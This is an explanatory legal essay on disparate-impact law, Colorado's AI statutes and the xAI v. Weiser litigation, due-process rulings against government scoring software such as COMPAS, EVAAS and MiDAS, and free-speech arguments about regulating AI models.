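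The Fair Housing Act also covers policies with discriminatory effects. A Dallas nonprofit claimed that Texas steered federal tax credits for low-income housing away from White neighborhoods. The state approved credits for 49.7% of proposed units in areas that were less than 10% White, compared with 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% White. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Act allows claims based on such effects. But Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a statistical gap alone is not enough. The plaintiff must identify a policy that caused the gap, and the defendant must have a chance to explain a valid purpose for the policy.

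Neither statute covers a 911 call. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 might, because it prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. Many agencies had long issued regulations interpreting it to cover unequal effects. Martha Sandoval relied on those regulations to sue Alabama for offering its driving test only in English. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court ruled against her, 5–4. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, and that private people could not sue to enforce regulations that went further. After that, a caller harmed by an unequal effect could only complain to an agency, which might not act.

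Disabled callers are somewhat better off, because the Court has assumed that Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers some unintended effects, though not all. Tennessee's Medicaid program cut its hospital coverage from 20 days a year per patient to 14, when 27.4% of disabled patients who used hospitals needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8% of other patients. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Court allowed the cut because disabled patients still had meaningful access to the same 14 days as everyone else.

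### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability. According to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*, he directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing statutes and regulations to the extent that they include such liability, and to reevaluate cases already under way.

The Department of Justice (2025) then removed the effects rules from its Title VI regulations on December 10, 2025. It did not invite public comment, relying on an exception for rules about grants, benefits and contracts. Its stated reasons in the Federal Register included the original public meaning of Title VI, compliance costs and a wish to "avoid constitutional concerns". Akerman's *The Department of Justice’s Final Rule Eliminates Liability for Disparate Impact Discrimination* connects the change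 to *Sandoval*. The connection is only partial because in *Sandoval* the Supreme Court barred private suits to enforce the effects rules but assumed, without deciding, that agencies could issue them.

Each agency has its own Title VI regulations, so the Justice Department's change did not alter those of other agencies. The U.S. Department of Transportation has since made the same amendment to its rules, citing the executive order and the Justice Department's example. An ambulance service funded by the health department would have to look at that department's regulations. But the administration has told its agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact cases, so it is unlikely to bring one whatever those regulations contain.

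A president cannot repeal a statute, so workers and tenants can still sue under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, but they have lost a good deal of help. In autumn 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles Title VII complaints, stopped pursuing those based only on unequal effects. Rejected applicants see only their own rejection, and may never learn a company's selection rates without an investigator who can demand its records.

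Illinois responded to *Sandoval* with the Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, which lets people sue state and local governments over methods that have a discriminatory effect based on race, color, national origin or gender. A Black caller in Illinois could sue under the act if a county chose the learned model, although no federal statute clearly allows such a suit. The act would help much less if the state legislature had ordered the county to use that model, because a later, more specific statute usually prevails over an earlier, general one.

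California's new rules on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027. They generally require businesses to let people opt out or appeal to a human, but they exempt some hiring and admissions tools if those tools work without unlawfully discriminating (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An employer that wants the exemption therefore has a reason to measure its software's effects.

### The argument that preventing disparities is discrimination

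The Justice Department's "constitutional concerns" go back to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which arose after New Haven discarded a firefighters' exam because of its racial results. The Court decided the case under Title VII and did not decide the constitutional question. Scalia agreed, but wrote separately that a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later.

Scalia began with the undisputed rule that a government that may not discriminate may not order private people to do so, as the Court had held in *Peterson*, the lunch-counter case. He then argued that disparate-impact law often does order them to discriminate, because an employer who fears liability has to look at the racial results of its policies and make decisions based on them. He considered whether the law could be defended as treating unequal effects as evidence of hidden intent, but he doubted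 that Title VII's provisions were narrow enough for that.

Sixteen years later, this argument became federal policy through the executive order. Colorado then supplied an AI law to test it on.

### Colorado's first law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, schooling, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It would probably have covered ambulance dispatch. Developers and deployers (the companies using the systems) had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

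The act defined that as any condition in which using an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected trait. Those traits included age, disability, race, sex and limited proficiency in English. Its exceptions included using a system solely to test for or prevent discrimination, and using one solely to expand "an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

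Most of the act's detailed duties concerned paperwork. Deployers had to run a risk-management program, assess each system at least once a year, and give people reasons for decisions that went against them. A company that met the act's requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of $20,000 per violation.

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on April 9, attacked the act on six grounds, including free speech, interstate commerce and vagueness. Its equal protection count focused on the diversity exception. xAI argued that Colorado had given it a choice: keep Grok, its AI model, as it was and risk penalties for any disparate impact, or build AI that promoted diversity and enjoy a "safe harbor". It added that the legislature had made no findings of past discrimination and set no end point,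 objections taken from the Supreme Court's rulings on Richmond's contracts and Harvard's admissions.

The United States asked to join the case on April 24. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government an unconditional right to intervene in equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important.

The Justice Department's complaint had two equal protection counts, one alleging that Colorado compelled discrimination and the other that it authorized discrimination. On the first count, the department argued that every model's results will include disparities, so companies facing liability would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared. "Demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance," it wrote, in a passage quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

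In the dispatch example, a penalty for each violation might push a vendor to raise Black callers' scores until the averages matched. That would be the race multiplier again, and a state that required it would have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

### Whether a duty to prevent disparities compels discrimination

The scope of Colorado's act depends on whether "unlawful" in its definition applies to "impact" as well as to "differential treatment". If it does, the act required care only against effects that some other law already prohibited. A gap in dispatch scores that broke no other law would not have counted, and the federal retreat from disparate impact would have narrowed Colorado's act too.

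xAI and the Justice Department read the act more broadly. They have some support from Governor Jared Polis, who complained when he signed it that it regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent. There is also a practical point in their favor. A company has to guard against foreseeable risks before any court has decided what is unlawful, so a cautious one would probably try to remove every disparity it found.

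But on either reading, if requiring companies to avoid unjustified effects is unconstitutional, Title VII's effects provisions are unconstitutional too. xAI did not ask the court to strike those provisions down. In the part of its complaint about interstate commerce, it relied on Title VII and the Fair Housing Act as laws that "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" to show that Colorado's act was unnecessary. In the equal protection count, however, it described the existing laws as banning intentional discrimination.

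The argument is weakest where it moves from "avoid disparities" to "sort people by race." In *Inclusive Communities*, Kennedy shared the concern that liability based on statistics alone would push defendants toward quotas, and said this could raise serious constitutional questions. He therefore restricted liability to arbitrary and unnecessary barriers and told judges to focus their orders on removing the offending practice by race-neutral means. With those limits, the Court upheld disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act.

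Since 1991, Title VII has also barred employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. Advancing five more Black applicants because they are Black would raise the ambulance company's score on the four-fifths rule from 0.70 to 0.80, but Title VII forbids it. The company would have to change its screening software for everyone, for example by dropping a question that doesn't predict who will be a good paramedic. Colorado's AI act contained no such ban, which was a flaw in its drafting, although Title VII still applied to employers in the state.

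Changes that use no trait can also work for dispatch. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White callers all have a survival gain of 0.30. If the vendor drops postcodes, and nothing else in the records takes their place, every one of them scores about 4.6 and the gap closes. A White caller in the mostly White postcode loses about a tenth of a point, and so does her Black neighbor. The model then predicts lifespans a little less accurately. If a neutral fix reduced accuracy much more than that, a company would face stronger pressure to calibrate by race, and the department would have a stronger argument.

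Scalia would reply that the vendor dropped postcodes because of the racial results, so race still drove the decision. The best-known test of that argument involves Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a selective public school in Virginia. In 2020 the Fairfax County school board abolished the school's entrance exam, reserved places for the top 1.5% of pupils at each middle school, and gave credit for experiences such as growing up in a poor family. Application readers did not know anyone's race. Asian American pupils' share of offers fell from 73% the year before to 54% under the new policy.

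In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld the policy, 2–1. The majority compared Asian American pupils with other applicants, not with their own earlier share of places. They made up about 49% of applicants and won a larger share of the places, so the court found no disparate impact on them. It also found no evidence that the board had meant to harm them, and held that wanting to improve access for other groups by neutral means was not a discriminatory purpose.

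The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that the lower court's ruling would let officials deliberately reduce one race's share of places as long as that race still did better than the others. His objection is strong if the board chose its criteria to move places from one group to another. A vendor that stops using postcodes has an easier case, particularly if it can show that they penalized healthy people for where they lived. The Court has never ruled on whether a neutral change made to shrink a racial gap needs special justification, and *xAI v. Weiser* could have required it to decide.

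The Justice Department's other count, on authorized discrimination, has trouble meeting the state action requirement, since a state is seldom responsible for private conduct that it only permits. The department's best precedent is *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967). California's voters had amended the state constitution to guarantee property owners the freedom to refuse to sell or rent to anyone they chose. The Supreme Court struck down the amendment, 5–4, because it went beyond repealing the fair-housing laws and encouraged private discrimination by giving it constitutional protection.

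Colorado's exception was much narrower than California's amendment. It applied only to the AI act, so a company that discriminated in the name of diversity could still be sued under Title VII or state civil-rights law. It covered only expanding a pool, such as by advertising jobs more widely, not choosing among the people in it. A multiplier for Black ambulance callers would not have qualified. Grok would not have qualified either, because the exception required a "sole purpose" and Grok is a general-purpose model. This makes xAI's supposed choice between liability and a safe harbor look unrealistic.

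Still, the exception was the most vulnerable part of the act. Colorado would have had trouble explaining why it excused unequal treatment for one purpose and regulated it for others. A court could have severed the exception and left the duty of care in place.

### The stay and the replacement law

No court ruled on any of this. Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, had called the law "really problematic" and did not oppose a pause. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred him from enforcing the act, or opening an investigation under it, over anything that happens up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session.

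The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is that replacement. It removed the duty of care and, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the requirements for risk-management programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. It also removed the exception for diversity. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time."

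The new law leaves discrimination to the statutes that already prohibit it, but it divides liability under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws between AI developers and deployers according to their fault. If a court awarded a caller $100,000 and found the dispatch vendor 70% at fault, the vendor would owe $70,000, and a contract clause shifting that amount to the ambulance company would be void. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. The maker of a general-purpose model would therefore not be liable if a company used it to rank callers without the maker's agreement.

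Most ambulance companies would be exempt from the law's other duties, because its sections on notices, explanations and human review generally do not apply to health providers covered by the federal medical privacy statute, or to vendors working for them. These providers need to give patients only a general notice that they use advanced technologies. But the liability section has no such exemption, so a caller could still use it if a state anti-discrimination law covered the claim.

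The new law neither requires anyone to prevent disparities nor excuses discrimination for the sake of diversity, so the provisions that the Justice Department's two counts challenged are gone. xAI would have to amend its complaint to challenge the new law, and its speech claims against the remaining disclosure duties look more promising than an equal protection claim. The political argument has continued despite the repeal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a July federal proposal aimed at state AI laws still singled out the old Colorado statute.

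The timing now depends on Weiser's rules, which the new law requires by January 1, 2027, the day it takes effect. His office published an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. If a decision-maker reviews software's output and reaches a decision that agrees with it, the draft presumes that the software materially influenced the decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same answer independently. The Chamber also asked for a one-year grace period. Weiser's office has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

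xAI has 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to request its injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. If Weiser adopts them on the last permitted day, that deadline falls on January 29. The docket had been almost silent since April when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated it on November 16, and its latest entry, from October 2, concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. Unless the judge changes the April order, Colorado's new law will take effect on January 1 without anyone able to enforce its disclosure rules, because only the attorney general may do so.

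## Court rulings on software that governments bought

No court has ruled on Colorado's AI law, but people have been suing over government scoring software since at least 2012. Many have won, and few had to prove discrimination. Most relied on procedural due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures when government takes someone's life, liberty or property. Others relied on an agency's duty to adopt its rules in public.

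### A sentencing score that used sex

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge had a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that a private company, Northpointe, designed to help corrections officials manage offenders. COMPAS rates people from 1 to 10 on their risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of violent crime, and Loomis scored high on all three. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation and sent Loomis to prison for six years.

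Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that he could not check a formula Northpointe kept secret, that the scores described groups and not him, and that COMPAS took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could at least check the report's 21 answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests. This safeguard is limited because correct answers still produce a bad score if the weights are wrong.

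The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought it treated being male as a risk factor. The state said it asked men and women the same questions and then compared each person with others of the same sex. These designs could push his score in opposite directions. Suppose a raw score is higher than 65% of women's scores but only 45% of men's. Ranking people within their own sex would give a woman with that score a 7 and a man a 5. Adding points for being male would give the man the higher score. The court never settled which design Northpointe had used. It held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate for everyone, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex.

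Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren*, the beer case, but the court noted that he had not brought an equal protection claim, so he had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on an improper factor. In an equal protection case, intermediate scrutiny would have required the state to justify using sex at all. *Loomis* is therefore weak support for the sex-table rule in the dispatch example.

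The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Reports containing the scores must include warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies have found that COMPAS may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. The court also required warnings that nobody had yet validated COMPAS for Wisconsin and that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing. Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without the scores. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

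### How courts decide what process is due

A due process claim has two parts. The person must first show that government is taking something the Constitution protects, such as a job under contract or a benefit that the law entitles them to. A court then decides which procedures government owes them, using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his file, and he argued that they should have held a hearing first. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed three things:

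- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the current procedures are to produce a mistake, and how much better procedures would help
- what those procedures would cost the government in money and effort

Eldridge lost because the decision to end his disability benefits depended mostly on medical reports and he could have a full hearing afterwards. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, which recipients needed to live on.

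Software affects the second factor most. When an agency cannot explain a score, neither the agency nor the person who wants to appeal it can easily show whether the score is right.

### Teacher scores in Houston

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. The program compared the growth in a teacher's pupils' test scores with the state average, then divided the difference by its margin of error. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories, so a teacher at −2.01 got a worse rating than one at −1.99, although that difference was meaningless. From 2012 to 2014, pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

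SAS kept its formula secret from the teachers and from the district, which never audited the scores. The district also refused to correct individual mistakes, explaining that it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for every teacher and that this might change everyone else's results.

The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith let their procedural due process claim go to trial. He relied on a 1982 appeals court decision about two air traffic controllers whom the government dismissed for using cocaine after a laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. The court held that the controllers should have been able to test the samples themselves. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because experts agree on how to detect cocaine but not on how to measure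 good teaching.

The district objected that due process could not force SAS to publish its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but said the proper remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact." By that reasoning, a company can keep its formula secret, but a government may then be unable to use it for decisions that require an explanation.

The teachers' other claims failed. They argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way to find good teachers, but Smith replied that rational-basis review lets governments use "blunt tools". Their equal protection claim alleged that supervisors had to match their classroom ratings to the scores. Smith doubted that this requirement sorted teachers into groups, and it would have passed rational-basis review even if it did. According to Education Week (2017), the method also put teachers of high achievers and of pupils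 learning English at risk of lower scores, but those groups do not trigger a stricter test.

The case settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not verify. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement ended the practice in Houston because no contractor was willing or able to meet the judge's standard.

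Smith distinguished *Loomis* in a footnote as a case where the score did not decide the outcome. The Houston school district argued that its scores did not decide outcomes either, because hearing officers could disregard them. Smith did not believe that they would, given the district's targets for removing teachers.

### Care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho's health department built its own program to set yearly budgets for adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community on Medicaid, but it bought one component, a set of assessment scales, from the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt. When the department cut budgets in 2011, it called its formula a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

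The lawsuit revealed how the formula worked. For one woman, K.C., the program started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, before making other adjustments. The age deduction raises an equal protection concern, and the plaintiffs' *Class Action Complaint* did allege an equal protection violation. But a court would have reviewed the deduction under the rational-basis test, and the plaintiffs won on other grounds.

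In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge Lynn Winmill of the federal district court in Idaho found the program that set participants' budgets so unreliable that it violated due process. The department had started with 3,512 records, many of them plainly wrong, and could use only 733. Officials estimated that up to 15% of participants would get budgets too small for their needs. When staff still reconsidered the program's figures, they had raised 62% of the budgets.

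Winmill applied *Mathews* to each part of the appeal process. For example, the department would not let participants use the completed assessment booklet as evidence, because the publisher feared that people would copy it. He held that the risk of mistakes outweighed the publisher's interest, which a protective order could protect. He also ordered the department to plan how to test and improve the program, and to find someone competent to help anyone appealing a cut. The department had to give reasons when it refused to raise a budget, and define "health and safety", the phrase used to decide appeals.

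The Ninth Circuit had already upheld an order blocking the cuts in 2015, because the department's notices did not give its reasons, which the Medicaid statute also requires (Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015)). An earlier extension of that order restored over $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho. Although the lawsuit blocked the cuts quickly, Idaho still has no replacement system. The parties settled in 2016, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

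Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Then the state switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which came from interRAI, a nonprofit network of researchers. Almost half of the people in the program lost hours. In one lawsuit, the plaintiffs said the average cut was 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

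A federal judge ruled in November 2016 that Arkansas's notices were inadequate and ordered the state to explain each cut in plain terms, with references to the method and the person's health. Before an agency adopts a general rule, it must usually publish the proposal and consider public comments, a procedure known as notice and comment. On May 14, 2018, state judge Wendell Griffen ruled that Arkansas had not given adequate public notice of the algorithm. The department responded that week with an emergency rule that would have let it keep using the algorithm without public notice. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt (Associated Press, 2018).

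The department adopted a new rule while its appeal was pending, and the judge then dissolved the injunction, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). A successful notice-and-comment claim requires an agency to consult the public, but the agency can often adopt much the same formula afterwards.

Arkansas switched to another algorithm in January 2019, using answers that nurses from the company Optum collected in people's homes. Ginger Elder lost all of her home care, and two other plaintiffs lost part of theirs. The state stopped providing the hours they had lost while they were appealing, which Medicaid rules forbid if the appeal is on time. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the right to adequate notice was clearly established, so the officials could not use qualified immunity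 to end the case at the start. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, Arkansas then settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to improve its notices and appeals.

### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, after developing it with private contractors. If a person had earned money at any time in a quarter but reported no income for some week of it, the software automatically found fraud (Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, 2019). Someone who worked in January, lost the job and truthfully reported no income in March could therefore be accused of lying. MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online account and treated a failure to reply as proof of fraud. The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It later reviewed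 about 22,000 findings that no employee had checked and concluded that about 93% were wrong.

People who had lost money sued in state and federal court. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that they could recover damages from the state for violating the due process clause of Michigan's constitution. Section 1983 would not have allowed damages against the state. The state then agreed to pay $20 million.

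The federal case, *Cahoo*, went less well for the plaintiffs. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, let claims proceed against agency officials because the plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS had cut off benefits without warning. The trial judge refused to certify a class, and by 2023 only four plaintiffs remained. The evidence showed that none of them had lost ongoing benefits. The state had taken their tax refunds or wages months or years after sending notices that they could appeal. The Sixth Circuit therefore gave the last two officials qualified immunity without deciding whether the notices were lawful (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*).

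Two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, remained in the case. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected their argument that the plaintiffs' injuries could not be traced to them. In 2022 the court also refused to reconsider whether the companies could count as state actors. But the Sixth Circuit's two decisions were about officials, and the claims against both companies were still pending when it issued the second. A caller who sued a dispatch vendor could cite Lawson's rulings as persuasive authority, but no other court would have to follow them.

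### Why equal protection seldom decided a case

| Case | Basis of the ruling | Equal protection |
|---|---|---|
| *Loomis*, Wisconsin | Due process (the state won, with limits on the score) | Loomis did not bring a claim |
| Houston teachers | Due process | The judge rejected the claim under rational-basis review |
| *K.W.*, Idaho | Due process | The plaintiffs alleged a violation but won on due process |
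| Arkansas home care | Due process and notice and comment | The rulings did not reach it |
| *Cahoo*, Michigan | Due process | The parties agreed to drop the claim |

*How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled People's Constitutional Due Process Rights* (2021), by the disability rights organization DREDF, lists three main arguments against these systems: due process, the duty to make rules in public, and the claim that deep cuts to home care violate the Americans with Disabilities Act by pushing people into institutions. It does not list equal protection as a main argument.

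Equal protection claims are hard to win partly because the test is lenient. Disabled people, Medicaid recipients and teachers get only rational-basis review, and Smith's opinion shows how little a government needs to satisfy it. The software's secrecy also makes a classification hard to prove. Loomis knew that COMPAS used his sex, but he could not find out whether that raised or lowered his score. Due process can lead to the same order with less proof, since a plaintiff who shows that nobody can verify a score does not also have to show why it is wrong.

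A due process ruling against a government's software does not decide the value tradeoff inside it. Judge Winmill did not bar Idaho from deducting money for age, and the Arkansas judges did not decide how many hours of care a person with quadriplegia should receive. If a government publishes its weights, explains each result and corrects its mistakes, these precedents offer little help to someone who just thinks the weights are unfair.

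### Rulings since 2024

Tennessee used a system built by the consulting firm Deloitte to decide who qualified for Medicaid. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a federal judge ruled after a trial that the state had violated the Medicaid statute, due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The system had often failed to load the right data or to put people in the right households, and the state had ended coverage for families who still qualified.

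A 2025 decision made such cases harder to bring in some states. Gillian Filyaw sued after Nebraska notified her in April 2024 that it was ending her Medicaid coverage, arguing that the notice was inadequate. In *Filyaw v. Corsi*, the Eighth Circuit ruled that sovereign immunity, which generally protects states from suits in federal court, barred her claim. People can still sue state officials for an order to stop an ongoing violation, but the court decided that she had not alleged one (ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*). Chief Judge Steven Colloton dissented. Filyaw petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that most federal appeals courts that had considered the question would have let her sue.

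Three years earlier, the same court had let the Arkansas plaintiffs continue because their benefits were reassessed every year, so the software could harm them again. Filyaw was challenging a single decision the state had already made. Counties do not share the states' immunity, so a suit that would be barred if a state ran the software may go ahead if a county runs it.

### What federal agencies must do

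Two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 set the rules for the federal government's own AI. The office's director, Russell Vought, added separate "unbiased AI" terms that December.

Memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights, health, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators and keep people responsible for its decisions. Where appropriate, they must also give the people it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The 2025 memo omits the Biden administration's 2024 requirement that agencies notify people when AI contributed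 to a decision against them.

M-25-22 applies these standards to purchasing. When agencies put contracts out to tender from about October 2025, they must tell bidders if they plan a high-impact use. The contracts must include terms that let agencies meet M-25-21's requirements, including by monitoring the product after delivery. A vendor may not train its public models on an agency's nonpublic data without consent.

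Houston would have failed these standards because it never audited its scores. But the memos bind only federal agencies, and neither requires vendors to disclose their weights to the people being scored or gives those people a right to sue. A state could easily copy the contract terms, which would make it easier to answer a judge's questions.

### If the state cannot explain the dispatch score

Suppose a statute requires the state health department to save the most years of life, and the department buys the learned model. A 70-year-old woman with heart failure, who calls several times a year, asks why she scored 4.53 and had to wait. The department cannot tell her because the vendor keeps the model's weights secret.

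The teachers' contracts gave them a protected interest in their jobs, but the caller may have no protected interest in an ambulance, which would defeat her due process claim. In *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), police in Colorado did not enforce a restraining order against a man who had taken his three daughters, and he killed them. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that their mother had no property interest in police enforcement, although state law appeared to make it mandatory. The caller could reply that police traditionally have discretion over arrests, whereas the dispatch law requires ambulances to be sent by score, but a court might well hold that a place in a queue is still not property.

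If she got past that, it would help her under *Mathews* that she could lose her life and that nobody could say how often the model was wrong. No court would require a hearing while she waited for an ambulance, but a court could require safeguards that delay nobody, such as independent testing, a record of the inputs for each call, and a review afterwards that corrects her file before she calls again. If the department couldn't provide these without the vendor's secrets, a judge could do as Smith suggested and stop it from using the scores.

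The state would rely on *Loomis* and argue that dispatchers can override the software. The plaintiff should then ask for records of how often they do. If they follow it on nearly every call, they look more like Houston's hearing officers than like the judge in *Loomis*, who would have imposed the same sentence without the software.

The notice-and-comment claim may be her best because it doesn't depend on a property interest. She would argue that the department made a statewide rule when it chose the model, and that the public could not comment on weights it had never seen. The department would answer that it had bought a product, not made a rule, and some states exempt purchasing from these procedures. That answer would be weaker if every ambulance company had to follow the scores. She would have no such claim if the legislature had written the formula into the statute, since notice-and-comment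 duties apply to agencies.

If she won, the department could propose the age-only rule instead. It would publish the formula and the life table, hold a hearing and adopt the rule. It could then show her exactly how it calculated her score, but a 40-year-old with half her gain would still get the ambulance first.

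## Free speech limits on dictating a model's values

Publishing the age-only rule would answer the due process objection, but the vendor that has to program it might still object on its own behalf. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make private parties express its views, even when a rule treats every group equally.

Suppose a state required every chatbot sold there to say that a scarce ambulance should go to the person with the most years left to live, whenever a user asks who should get it. An equal protection claim would fail because the law would bind all companies alike and would not decide who gets an ambulance. The law would still compel speech, meaning that the government would be making a private speaker express something it would not choose to say. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement to salute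 the flag even though it applied to every pupil. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that officials may not prescribe "what shall be orthodox" in matters of opinion.

Few legislatures would write a law that crude. They are more likely to regulate what a model does, which incidentally affects the text it produces.

### xAI's argument against Colorado

xAI made a speech claim of this kind against Colorado's first AI act, alongside its equal protection claim. The company begins with how engineers build a model. In one simplified example, a model links "basketball" to Nikola Jokić of Denver with a weight of 0.6 and to Shai Gilgeous-Alexander of Oklahoma City with a weight of 0.3, so it names Jokić as the best player. A developer who supports Oklahoma City could train the model on friendlier data until the second weight reached 0.9, and the answer would change. Value tradeoffs can enter a model in the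 same way.

xAI's argument then has five steps:

1. Choosing a model's training data, feedback and standing instructions is expression.
2. The model's answers, predictions and recommendations are speech, even though a machine produces them.
3. Users have a First Amendment right to receive that speech.
4. Colorado's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force xAI to change both its choices and Grok's answers, and it would do so because of their content.
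5. The law must therefore pass strict scrutiny, and it fails because existing discrimination laws serve the same purpose with less effect on speech.

xAI argues that the law was based on content because it covered answers about jobs and housing but not answers about protein folding. It also argues that the exception for increasing diversity was viewpoint discrimination, because the state excused unequal results that it approved of.

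### Whether building a model is expression

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies remove or rank posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to get a mix of views it prefers. Justice Samuel Alito called that part of the opinion nonbinding, because the Court decided only to send both cases back.

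Kagan's reasoning fits Grok's written instructions well. One instruction is not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated, which is much like an editor's guidance to reporters. The reasoning fits less well where nobody chose the result. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts are hateful. Kagan also did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit considered California's limits on personalized feeds for children and treated whether an algorithm is expressive as depending on the facts about that algorithm.

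xAI supplies an example that cuts against it. A blogger asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to fill up the car. Grok answered "drive" and the others answered "walk", which xAI attributes to "eco-bias". A simpler explanation is that the others failed to notice that the car has to be there. If so, the difference shows a mistake in reasoning and not a competing philosophy, and a state that required companies to fix such mistakes would not be suppressing anyone's views.

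The company also says the details of Grok's design are "irrelevant to this lawsuit". That position is risky after *Moody*, because the Court sent those cases back for lower courts to examine what the laws covered and which of the platforms' activities were expressive.

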